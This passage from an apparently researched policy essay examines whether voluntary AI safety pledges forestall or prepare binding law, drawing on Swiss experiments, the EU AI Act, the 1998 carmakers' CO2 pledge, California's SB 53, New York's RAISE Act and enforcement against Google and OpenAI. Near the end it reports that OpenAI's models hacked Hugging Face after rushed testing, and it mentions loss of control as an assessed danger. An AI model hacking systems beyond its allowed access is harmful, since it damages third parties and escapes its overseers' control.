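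The result for activists and officials is the most troubling for supporters of regulation, because activists would have to organise the campaign for a rule and officials would have to write it. If a modest promise can satisfy these two groups, it could head off regulation even if voters, who may barely follow the issue, never hear of it.

*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) contrasts the result for whole industries with a study in which commitments by individual firms moderately increased support for regulation. One possible explanation is that a single firm's promise shows that a rule is workable and draws attention to the companies that haven't made it, while an industry-wide promise suggests that the problem is already being handled.

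A group in Zürich has done much of the later work, using Switzerland as a test case because its citizens vote directly on many laws. They voted on the Responsible Business Initiative, which would have made international guidelines on business and human rights binding on Swiss companies (Rudolph, Kolcava and Bernauer, 2022, *Public demand for extraterritorial environmental and social public goods provision*). In *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021) examined whether companies could weaken support for such rules by acting voluntarily first.

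NRP 73's project summary, *Voluntary corporate environmental initiatives*, reports that voluntary measures can lower citizens' support for regulation if companies commit to external audits and keep cooperating across sectors. Overall, citizens still supported robust regulation.

If pledges reduce the demand for law only when outsiders check the companies, a vague pledge shouldn't reduce it much, and a pledge that does is more likely to be worth something. The danger is that an audit could reassure people while missing real problems. The Seoul commitments required no audits, but the Joint Commitment calls for them. If the Swiss result carries over, the Joint Commitment could reduce the demand for law more than earlier pledges did, and whether the public was right to be reassured would depend largely on how independent the auditors are.

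Voter support was also not enough to produce binding rules in Switzerland. The Responsible Business Initiative won a narrow majority of the popular vote in November 2020 but failed because most cantons rejected it.

### What happens when someone exposes a weak pledge

If pledges lower the demand for law, critics might hope to restore it by showing that the pledges are weak. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested this in late 2019 on 2,112 people representative of Swiss voters by age, gender, education and region.

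Each participant read about either plastic packaging in shops or greenhouse gas emissions from imported cars. One group then read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second read about the industry's voluntary efforts, such as retailers' promise to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes. A third read that text and then a magazine-style article accusing the companies of greenwashing. The article about retailers said that replacing plastic with paper made no ecological sense. Participants then rated statements on a seven-point scale.

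| Outcome, for readers of the greenwashing article | Difference from readers of the neutral text |
|---|---|
| Belief that voluntary measures work | Down 0.68 points |
| Belief that protecting the environment suits the companies' economic interest | Down 0.48 points |
| Support for compulsory reporting by companies | No significant change |
| Support for a law to cut use of the products drastically | No significant change |

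The accusation clearly damaged trust in the pledges but barely changed what people wanted the government to do. Readers of the accusation were 0.16 points more supportive of compulsory reporting than people who had read only about the companies' efforts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clearest increase was in support for reporting by car importers, at 0.27 points in the same comparison.

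Responses differed with participants' political views. People on the left and those with strong environmental views became less supportive of regulation after reading about voluntary efforts, and the accusation didn't raise their support above that of the neutral group. People on the right tended to become more supportive of regulation after reading the accusation. Kolcava suggests that many participants already held firm views, and that support for regulating plastic may have been too high to rise much further.

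This suggests that critics of AI companies can't rely on proving safety-washing to win support for a law. People can conclude that the companies are insincere without concluding that a particular bill is the right response, so critics would still have to make the case for the bill.

Another Swiss experiment, reported in *Is sustainable finance a dangerous placebo*, found no crowding out among 2,051 people who faced a real referendum on a climate law. The chance to invest in a climate-conscious fund did not reduce their support for climate regulation, even though they seemed to overestimate how much good the fund would do. So people can overrate a voluntary measure and still want a law, in which case the gap in the invented example would be much less harmful. But investing one's own money differs from reading about an industry's pledge, and may even strengthen a person's commitment to the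 cause.

No experiment of this kind appears to have been published on AI safety pledges. A useful one would tell one group about the Seoul commitments, a second about the commitments and the companies that failed to publish frameworks, and a third about a version with independent audits. It would then ask these groups and a control group about a specific bill. State legislators and their staff would be especially worth including, given what Malhotra and colleagues found about officials.

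### Empty promises between governments

Research on international law shows what governments do after they make a promise. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), by Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui, compares governments' ratification of human rights treaties with their records on abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. Ratifying a treaty did not by itself improve a government's behaviour, and sometimes went with worse behaviour. They argued that governments could ratify for show because the treaties had little enforcement power. But countries with stronger links to international civil society groups did improve, which suggests that organised groups can use even an empty promise to press a government to keep it.

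Later work challenged the more pessimistic half of that finding. In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved over Time* (2014), Christopher Fariss argued that monitors had become better at finding abuses and stricter about what counted as abuse, so a government could treat people better and still get the same score. When he corrected for this in later work, countries that had ratified treaties tended to have better records.

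The dispute matters for scoring AI companies because a company that lets outsiders look closely will have more of its failures on record than one that publishes nothing. A bad record may therefore partly reflect better monitoring. The comparison is limited, though, because human rights treaties are binding law, even when they are weakly enforced. The findings show that binding law doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but they don't establish that a voluntary pledge would have done worse or would have prevented a stronger treaty.

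In *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010), Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack argue that when powerful states disagree about who should bear the burden of a rule, they use nonbinding soft law to undermine binding hard law, or the reverse. Lawyers often describe soft law instead as a complement to hard law that fills gaps or leads to treaties. One of Shaffer and Pollack's examples is the dispute between Europe and the United States over genetically modified food. Binding trade law favoured rules based on scientific risk assessment, while the EU wanted more room for precaution. Both sides took the dispute to an international body that writes nonbinding food standards, because those standards could influence how trade judges read the binding agreement.

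To displace law in this way, a government or company only has to persuade officials, not the public, that a less binding text is good enough. The American proposal in Geneva for a nonbinding agreement on autonomous weapons is one example, and OpenAI's request that California accept a voluntary federal agreement as compliance with state rules is another. An older example comes from the chemical industry, where, according to a report cited by Maxwell and colleagues, Union Carbide used the industry's voluntary programme, Responsible Care, as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices.

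### Public demand for AI regulation

American polls show little sign that AI pledges have satisfied the public. In a survey from August 2024, a year after the first White House commitments, the Pew Research Center found that 58% of adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far. In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

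Voluntary pledges could have reduced public demand for law even if support for regulation is high, because support might have been higher without them. But if most people want rules after two years of voluntary commitments, weak public demand is unlikely to be the main reason Congress has passed no frontier safety law.

One explanation is that most people have probably never heard of the Seoul commitments. In the experiments, all participants read about the pledge just before answering, so it affects their opinions more than it would in ordinary life. The pledges also cover only some of people's worries about AI. A promise to test AI models for biological weapons risks does not address fears of losing a job or of what a chatbot might tell a child.

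Telling a pollster you favour a law is also much easier than campaigning for one. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, a pledge works by making people less willing to spend time and money on organising, and a poll doesn't measure that willingness. Large majorities can favour AI rules while few people write to a legislator or change their vote over them.

Crowding out therefore seems more likely among officials than among voters. Officials know about the pledges and meet the companies that signed them, and they often need a reason to put off a difficult bill. Mike Johnson's appeal to corporate responsibility in September 2026 was one such reason. But a politician who never wanted a law can also cite a pledge, so such statements are weak evidence that the pledge changed anything.

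California is the best available test, since its legislators considered SB 1047 soon after the Seoul summit. They passed the bill even though OpenAI had cited voluntary commitments in arguing against it. Wiener had used such commitments to argue for the bill.

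## Whether voluntary pledges prepare the ground for law

Wiener failed to get SB 1047 enacted, but a year later California enacted SB 53, which made several of the companies' promises compulsory. This is an example of hardening, in which a soft-law commitment later becomes hard law. It complicates the premise that pledges forestall law, because some lawmakers may draft a bill from the same pledge that gives their colleagues a reason to wait.

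Soon after the first White House commitments, Ee and O'Brien (2023) wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it remained to be seen whether the pledges would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". Enough laws have passed since then to attempt an answer.

### How a promise becomes a duty

Supporters of voluntary commitments often cite aviation. According to Wildeford, airlines adopted safety practices and technical standards through their industry associations, and federal regulators later built formal rules on them. He describes a similar path for AI, in which one company writes a policy, governments bring several companies together behind a joint pledge, and the practice becomes normal in the industry. Legislators can then write it into law if too many companies ignore it or it isn't enough.

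Pledges help legislators partly by supplying wording that companies have already tried to follow. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as a best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Lawmakers took the voluntary practice as evidence that a legal duty would be workable, and concluded from the uneven compliance that they needed one.

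The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act made the same argument. A New York State Senate release noted that many companies had committed to write safety plans but that no law required them to. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* quotes Alex Bores saying that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law". Bores overstated what companies had pledged, as Wiener had in his similar claim about SB 1047. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 carried fines of up to $30 million, which were not part of any company's pledge.

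Pledges also build expertise. Companies hire people to run the tests they have promised, and outside researchers learn to tell a good framework from a weak one. Some of these people go on to help write rules. CSIS gives the example of Yoshua Bengio, who supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another of the Code's working groups and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047.

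A company that keeps its pledge may also want a law that binds its rivals. Suppose it spends $10 million a year on safety tests that a rival skips. A law requiring the tests might cost the company another $1 million in paperwork and cost the rival $11 million. The company has good reason to support that law, which would remove a $10 million disadvantage for $1 million. If the law also required outside audits that cost every developer $20 million, the company would pay $21 million to remove the same disadvantage, so it would probably oppose the audits. A signatory may therefore support legislation only up to about the level of its own current practice.

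Voluntary practices can harden into law without a legislature. When deciding whether a company was negligent, courts often look at what similar companies do. Wildeford notes that if most developers come to test their models for a particular danger, the practice can become part of what courts mean by reasonable care. An injured person could then cite that practice as evidence against a company that skipped the test.

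The aviation comparison is weakest on time. Airlines had decades to develop their standards, and many safety laws followed disasters. Wildeford mentions the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania, whose collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. If lawmakers wait for a similar disaster from frontier AI, it could kill far more people.

Some pledges never become law, and their signatories may not want them to. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, emphasise that governments and firms often prefer softer arrangements to fully binding ones. But Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *The Interaction of Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, distinguish how parties design an agreement from its later effects. Legislators can still copy a pledge's terms into law even if a company signed it hoping to avoid legislation.

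### The red lines that Europe dropped and then enacted

In 2018 the European Commission convened 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining red lines. According to Metzinger's account in Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, after several workshops the two men proposed red lines against research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

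Industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. The April 2019 guidelines contained neither that phrase nor the word "non-negotiable". They referred instead to tensions between ethical principles, which developers should weigh and document. The change was already clear in March, when Metzinger (2019) wrote in *AI at the Service of Society*, slides for the European Parliament, that there were no longer any non-negotiable red lines.

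Twenty-three of the experts came from companies, and representatives of lobbying associations brought the industry's share to half. Only four specialised in ethics. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, also a member of the group, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, had made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on passages for the guidelines, shared his disappointment.

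Academics, rather than industry, were behind one of the deletions. A section on long-term risks, including AI systems that become independent of people, was cut to a footnote after Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the result a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best text on the subject in the world.

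Writing the guidelines also delayed work on legislation. The same experts were supposed to recommend how the EU should regulate AI, but they interrupted that discussion in November 2018 because they feared the guidelines would be late. Metzinger believed that companies prolonged ethical debates precisely to delay legislation. The interruption is one of the few documented cases in which work on a voluntary AI text directly delayed work on a binding one, though the delay probably lasted only months.

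The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years after the guidelines came out. Article 5 of the proposal listed prohibited practices, and the Parliament and the Council expanded the list before adopting the law in 2024. The table compares the final Act with the four red lines that Metzinger and Bergmann proposed.

| Proposed red line | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | A ban on social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated harm. The 2021 proposal covered only public authorities, and the final law covers companies too |
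| Automated identification by facial recognition | A ban on real-time identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people |
| AI systems that operate in disguise | No ban, but a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious |
| Research on autonomous weapons | No rule, because the Act exempts military AI |

Article 5 also bans practices that were not on their list, such as inferring employees' emotions at work in most circumstances. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Prohibitions that industry had kept out of a voluntary text therefore became some of the most heavily penalised rules in European technology law.

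The guidelines can't fully explain why the Commission reversed course, since they no longer contained the red lines. A second report by the same expert group, in June 2019, did recommend a ban on mass scoring of individuals. That July, Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation as part of her programme for the Commission presidency. But the Commission's white paper of February 2020 disappointed many members of the group. Two of the group's ethicists complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. In early 2021, before the proposal came out, campaign groups and more than a hundred members of the European Parliament asked the Commission for red lines.

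The change of procedure probably mattered too. As co-authors in the expert group, companies could bargain over each word. They could lobby against a legislative proposal but had no vote on it. The bans may also have cost most of them little, because few large technology firms made much money from scoring citizens or identifying people for the police. The ethics guidelines therefore didn't limit how strict the law could be, but they also did little to bring about these prohibitions. At most, the workshops gave campaigners and officials an early list to work from.

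### From company frameworks to binding rules

The frontier safety laws can be traced much more clearly to voluntary measures, starting with Anthropic's 2023 policy and continuing with the frameworks that companies promised at Seoul. By the end of 2025, the EU, California and New York had adopted rules based on safety frameworks, and Illinois followed in 2026.

In the United States, companies' voluntary practice helped legislators to pass a law, while in Europe it helped to define a law that already existed. The AI Act required providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. It described these duties broadly, and the Code of Practice filled in the details. According to CSIS, researchers at Oxford found that the Code's safety measures closely matched what companies had already written in their own frameworks.

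CSIS compared nine texts up to June 2026. Six were state bills: SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York, SB 315 in Illinois, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the safety chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul commitments, and a model transparency law that Anthropic had proposed to legislators. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted or summarised version, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. The modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the strictest failed. The table shows some of the duties on which they differ.

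| Text | Full shutdown of a model | Outside audit or evaluation | Deadline for reporting incidents | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | No | Companies explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | None | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | Yearly audit | 72 hours | Yes |
| SB 53 | No | Companies disclose whether they used one | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes |
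| RAISE, as signed | No | Companies disclose whether they used one | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Compulsory | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Expected, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, alongside a separate EU directive |

The Code allows fairly wide exceptions to its requirement for outside evaluation. A provider doesn't need an outside evaluator if its model is similar to one already known to be safe, or if it can't find anyone qualified.

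The American laws omit much of what earlier bills and drafts contained. Nobody revived SB 1047's shutdown rule. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Earlier drafts had also let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered. A California State Assembly analysis shows that late amendments replaced this power with a yearly report to the legislature in which the state's technology department recommends changes. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) describes the law as a pared-down successor to SB 1047.

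RAISE changed even more. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred companies from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Poised to Enact First-of-Its-Kind AI Safety Law*. It also required a yearly independent audit and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025). The version Governor Kathy Hochul settled on that December dropped the release ban and the audit, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation to $1 million.

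The release ban is the most important of these losses, because it was the nearest equivalent to the Seoul promise to stop. In Europe a version of that promise survived. Under the Code, signatories go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, although they largely define "acceptable" themselves. CSIS illustrates the American gap with Anthropic's Mythos, which the company withheld from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. This was consistent with the Seoul pledge, but CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled it and that another company might have released the model. (The later export directive against Fable 5 did not rest on a safety law.)

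The laws also contain provisions that the pledges lacked. Companies that ignore their duties can now face penalties, which under SB 53 can reach $1 million per violation. Companies must report serious incidents to officials, and in California and Illinois their employees have legal protection if they report certain dangers. The duties also apply to large developers that never signed a pledge.

### Groundwork or a ceiling

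One reading of this history is that the pledges laid the groundwork for law. A practice that one company invented in 2023 was compulsory for the largest developers in California by the start of 2026, which is quick for American legislation. SB 1047, which would have required much more than companies were used to doing, failed, but the less demanding SB 53 passed. Later legislatures could then add to it, as Illinois did by requiring audits.

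The other reading is that industry practice limited what the law could require. On this view, companies decided in their own frameworks what they could comfortably do, and legislators then treated anything beyond that as extreme. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect". After California settled on disclosure, the New York and Massachusetts bills moved rapidly towards the same position. RAISE is the best evidence for this reading, because New York's legislators had passed a stricter text before the state ended up with one much closer to California's.

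SB 53 also refers directly to industry practice. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, large developers must describe how they approach incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. This could raise the standard as practice improves. But when leading companies weaken their policies, as several did in 2026, the best practices that others must consider also weaken.

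A federal law could turn this informal ceiling into a legal one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a national law should let agencies set standards and should give the public recourse against companies that release unreasonably dangerous models. The group notes that California's legislature passes hundreds of separate bills a year, which makes an outdated definition fairly easy to correct. If Congress, which passes far fewer bills, copied SB 53 and overrode stricter state rules, the whole country might be left with the standards of 2025 for a long time.

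The ceiling reading, that industry practice limits what can pass, does not easily explain Illinois or the stricter proposal in the Massachusetts Senate. Legislators in both states were going beyond that practice within a year of SB 53. The groundwork reading does not easily explain why California and New York both left out the promise to stop. Companies had accepted that promise in writing, so it should have been among the easiest commitments to turn into law.

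### The European carmakers' promise of 1998

An older case shows how long binding rules can take to follow when a pledge replaces a law. In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, 25% less than in 1995. Japanese and Korean manufacturers promised to reach the same figure by 2009.

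Milor (2025), in *Beyond Voluntary*, reconstructs the negotiations from the archives of the carmaker PSA, which include many papers from the carmakers' association, ACEA. Environment ministers wanted 120 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. In 1997 the carmakers offered a cut of only 9.5%, and the Commission rejected it as business as usual. In February 1998 officials showed them ideas for a binding directive, including financial penalties and sales bans. The companies also feared the European Parliament, which had mentioned 90 grams. Renault warned in a memo that Parliament's involvement would make the directive "uncontrollable". Within weeks ACEA offered 140 grams, the level the Commission had indicated it would accept.

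The threat of law therefore produced a much better pledge than the companies had first offered, as Segerson and Miceli's bargaining model would predict. But ACEA also stated its aim of forestalling regulation more plainly than nearly all other signatories of voluntary pledges. Its commitment said that the agreement was a "complete and sufficient substitute" for new regulation as long as ACEA kept its word.

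Milor's archives show that the agreement was the Commission's idea and that the companies were reluctant, which complicates the usual story of an all-powerful lobby. The Commission's industry department had told the companies from the start that it might reconsider the 120-gram target. It preferred a voluntary deal because this kept the environment department and Parliament out of the decision. Officials can have their own reasons to choose soft law, apart from what companies ask for.

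The figures below, from the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010), show average emissions from new cars in grams per kilometre.

| Year | European makers | Japanese makers | Korean makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 169.2 | 179.6 | 184.2 |
| 2003 | 162.5 | 172.0 | 178.7 |
| 2006 | 159.7 | 161.4 | 164.3 |
| 2008 | **152.3** (promised 140) | 153.7 | 151.5 |
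| 2009 | 145.1 | **142.6** (promised 140) | **141.8** (promised 140) |

The European makers missed their target by 12.3 grams, having made about three-quarters of the promised cut from the 1995 average of 186.5 grams that Milor gives. They had seemed on track halfway through, when they did better than the agreement's interim range of 165 to 170 grams for 2003, but over the next three years they improved by less than 3 grams. The Japanese and Korean makers came much closer to their targets, but they had an extra year, and the Commission attributes part of the 2009 fall to the financial crisis.

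By 2006 it was clear that the European makers would miss the target, according to Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009). The campaign group says that this failure inspired the binding targets. In February 2007 the Commission announced its plan to legislate, and in April 2009 the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009). The regulation set an average of 130 grams, which applied to 65% of each manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and to all of them from 2015. It also set a target of 95 grams for 2020.

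Until 2018 a manufacturer paid a penalty of €5 per car for the first gram over its target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. A manufacturer 5 grams over would have paid 5 + 15 + 25 + (2 × 95) = €235 per car, or €235 million if a million of its cars counted towards the target.

Parts of the voluntary agreement prepared the ground for this law. Legislators kept the idea of an average across all the cars a company sells, and they used the emissions monitoring system that the EU had set up in 2000 to track progress. But they replaced collective reporting, which had protected the worst performers. ACEA had reported only a collective figure under the pledge because German manufacturers of large cars feared that the Commission would single them out. The regulation set a target for each manufacturer and required the Commission to publish whether the manufacturer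 had met it.

Emissions then fell faster. The average new car sold in the EU in 2015 emitted 119.6 grams, 20 grams less than in 2010, according to the European Commission's *Reported CO2 emissions from new cars continue to fall* (2016). That is 4 grams less each year, compared with about 2 grams between 2000 and 2007. Fuel prices, car taxes and technology had also changed, so the regulation was not the only cause. All these figures come from laboratory tests, and cars emit more on the road.

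The pledge delayed binding rules by about nine years, if a directive begun in 1998 would have taken as long to pass and come into force as the rules the Commission began work on in 2007. The ministers' goal of 120 grams gives a similar range, since the EU reached it in 2015, ten years after the original date and five years after the latest one. Nine years is probably near the upper end, because member states had already rejected the Commission's proposals for carbon taxes on cars and might have blocked or weakened a directive too. Emissions still fell throughout the delay.

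### What would have happened without the pledges

The nine-year estimate depends on a directive that never passed. Every claim about how AI pledges affect legislation has the same problem, because we can't observe the law that legislators would have written if companies had promised nothing. Without the Seoul commitments, California might have passed a stricter law, because companies would have had no voluntary record to point to, or no law at all, because nobody would have shown that safety frameworks were workable.

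Comparing similar cases helps a little. While the Commission was negotiating the carbon dioxide pledge, the EU was also setting limits on other exhaust pollutants through ordinary legislation. Milor recounts that members of Parliament used amendments to tighten the pollutant limits, as environmental groups wanted, which they could not do with the voluntary agreement. The industry, the institutions and the period were the same, so this is decent evidence that choosing a pledge led to a weaker result. It isn't conclusive, because the Commission's industry department considered pollutants more urgent than carbon dioxide and might have let a carbon dioxide directive stall.

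Pledges don't always delay a law for long. Carmakers made a voluntary agreement on pedestrian safety in 2001, and the EU turned it into a directive in 2003.

Comparing jurisdictions can't show how AI law develops without a pledge, because the same companies made the same promises to all of them. The Seoul commitments, for example, apply in every American state. But Illinois requires audits and California doesn't, although legislators in both states knew of the same pledge, so the pledge can't have determined the result by itself.

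Jurisdictions also copy one another. The sponsors of RAISE cited the EU's new rules as proof that their bill was feasible, in the New York State Senate's *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*. CSIS calls the process "coevolution", in which the same companies, academics and campaign groups took part in one negotiation after another. Some of what the laws share didn't come from pledges, since most of the state bills take their threshold of computing power from Biden's 2023 executive order, which was binding. Five similar laws are therefore much weaker evidence that pledges prepare the ground for law than five independently written laws would be.

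Comparing duties may be more useful than comparing places. If pledges prepare the ground for law, the duties that companies promised at Seoul should have become law more often than duties they didn't promise. The evidence from the American laws in CSIS's comparison is mixed.

| | Usually became law | Usually dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Promised at Seoul | Writing and publishing a framework, assessing and reducing risks, security | Withholding a model whose risks are too high |
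| Not promised at Seoul | Incident reports, whistleblower protection | Full shutdown, compulsory audits, identity checks on customers who rent computing power |

Whether companies had pledged a duty predicts only moderately well whether it becomes law. The duty's potential cost to them seems to be a better predictor. Incident reporting is cheap and became law without a pledge, whereas withholding a finished model could cost a company a fortune, and that duty did not become law despite the pledge. Companies also tend to promise what is cheap, so low cost probably explains some of the apparent success of pledged duties. With so few laws, one more could change the pattern. If Massachusetts enacts a requirement for evaluations every four months, it will have imposed an expensive duty that goes well beyond anything companies accepted at Seoul.

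## How pledges can be used to hold signatories to account

Defenders of voluntary pledges can answer the charge of safety-washing by pointing out that even a company that signed in bad faith has put a standard in writing. Journalists, regulators and courts can judge the company by that standard even if it never becomes law. The strength of this answer depends on what they can do when a company fails to meet the standard.

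### Public exposure and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known attempt to shame a signatory concerns Google. In the 2023 White House commitments, Google agreed to publish a report on each significant new model. Fortune (2025) found similar promises in a G7 code of conduct and in the Seoul commitments. At Seoul, Google also agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing its models.

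Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. When Fortune asked about this two weeks later, a spokesperson said the model had been tested before release. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, the first report appeared almost a month after the release and did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. It published further reports up to June, but none named the testers or indicated whether they included any government.

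On 29 August, sixty British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by PauseAI UK (2025). TIME reported that the signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. They asked the company to clarify its commitments on deployment and government testing, and to set a timeline for publishing safety evaluations of all future models, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025). Google said it was keeping its commitments. It told TIME that it had shared the model with Britain's AI Security Institute, but only after the release.

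The complaint about outside testers is stronger than the one about lateness. A reference to unnamed testers hardly explains how outsiders take part, and Google had not said whether governments were involved even when reporters asked. On lateness, neither the White House nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for model reports, and PauseAI claims only that the delay broke the "spirit" of the relevant commitment. Still, people who used the model in its first weeks had no report to consult.

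The campaign got Google to disclose when the institute had received the model, but it is harder to show that Google changed its practice. Within six months of the letter, Google was in another dispute about missing evaluations, this time over Deep Think. The institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon by October 2026, but the British government attributed this to its own negotiations over access and did not mention the letter.

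Meta and xAI had arguably disclosed less about their models, but Google was also an unusually easy target because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and a reputation for caution to protect. Shaming works much better on companies that already care what people think of their safety record.

### Broken promises as deceptive statements

A public pledge usually isn't a contract, because nobody gave the company anything in return for it. But it can be evidence that the company deceived people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Brock, the invented company that still advertises tests it has stopped running, would be a fairly easy case. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because the company may have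 meant it and later changed its mind. A regulator would also have to show that the pledge mattered to customers, which could be difficult because someone who uses a chatbot for homework has probably never heard of the Seoul commitments.

The FTC has used this method to enforce privacy promises. Facebook settled with the agency over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement.

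Investors have a similar remedy. Securities law prohibits false or misleading statements that would matter to a reasonable investor, and a safety promise could matter a great deal to someone buying shares in an AI company. Duball recounts that Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its prospectus for a share sale. Such warnings give a company some protection, because investors can't easily claim that it hid a risk they had read about.

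Several plaintiffs have brought deception claims against OpenAI, though mostly not over its pledges. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued the company and Sam Altman, alleging that they had concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The state is suing partly under its deceptive trade practices law and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). These allegations concern what OpenAI told ordinary users about a product much more than what it promised governments about catastrophic risk.

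A private lawsuit from the same month, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), includes a claim of "negligent undertaking". Under this doctrine, someone who volunteers to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly. If courts applied it to safety pledges, a company could take on a legal duty by making a voluntary promise and starting to carry it out. Neither case is known to have reached a judgment.

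The FTC also confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over risks to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026) notes that the companies had signed the Joint Commitment at the White House the day before. The FTC was not among the agencies Trump had said he expected to deal with misuse of AI. It subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October (Washenko, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a summary of reports by ABC and CBS, states that officials are looking for unfair or deceptive acts but have not described any particular conduct, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether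 the investigation covers broken pledges.

Even an unsuccessful case could produce useful evidence, because investigators can demand internal documents. According to company emails seen by *The New York Times*, which Duball cites, OpenAI executives pressed for faster testing months before the company's models hacked Hugging Face, and staff concerns about security went unheeded. Emails like these can reveal whether a company believed its public statements. Without them, outsiders have to infer this from its lobbying.

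### Enforcing a company's own framework under SB 53

California's SB 53 avoids most of these difficulties. Because the law requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, the state doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on a framework or was misled by it. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a campaign group that finds a breach has to persuade his office to act.

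The Midas Project made the first public complaint in February 2026, over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI argued that its framework was ambiguous, and the group replied that the company should have clarified the wording before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company may choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it.

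A second complaint, made in September, is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the law's requirements. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company promised to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also promised to assign the model one of three risk tiers for each danger, which would determine the safeguards. But the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra don't include these tiers.

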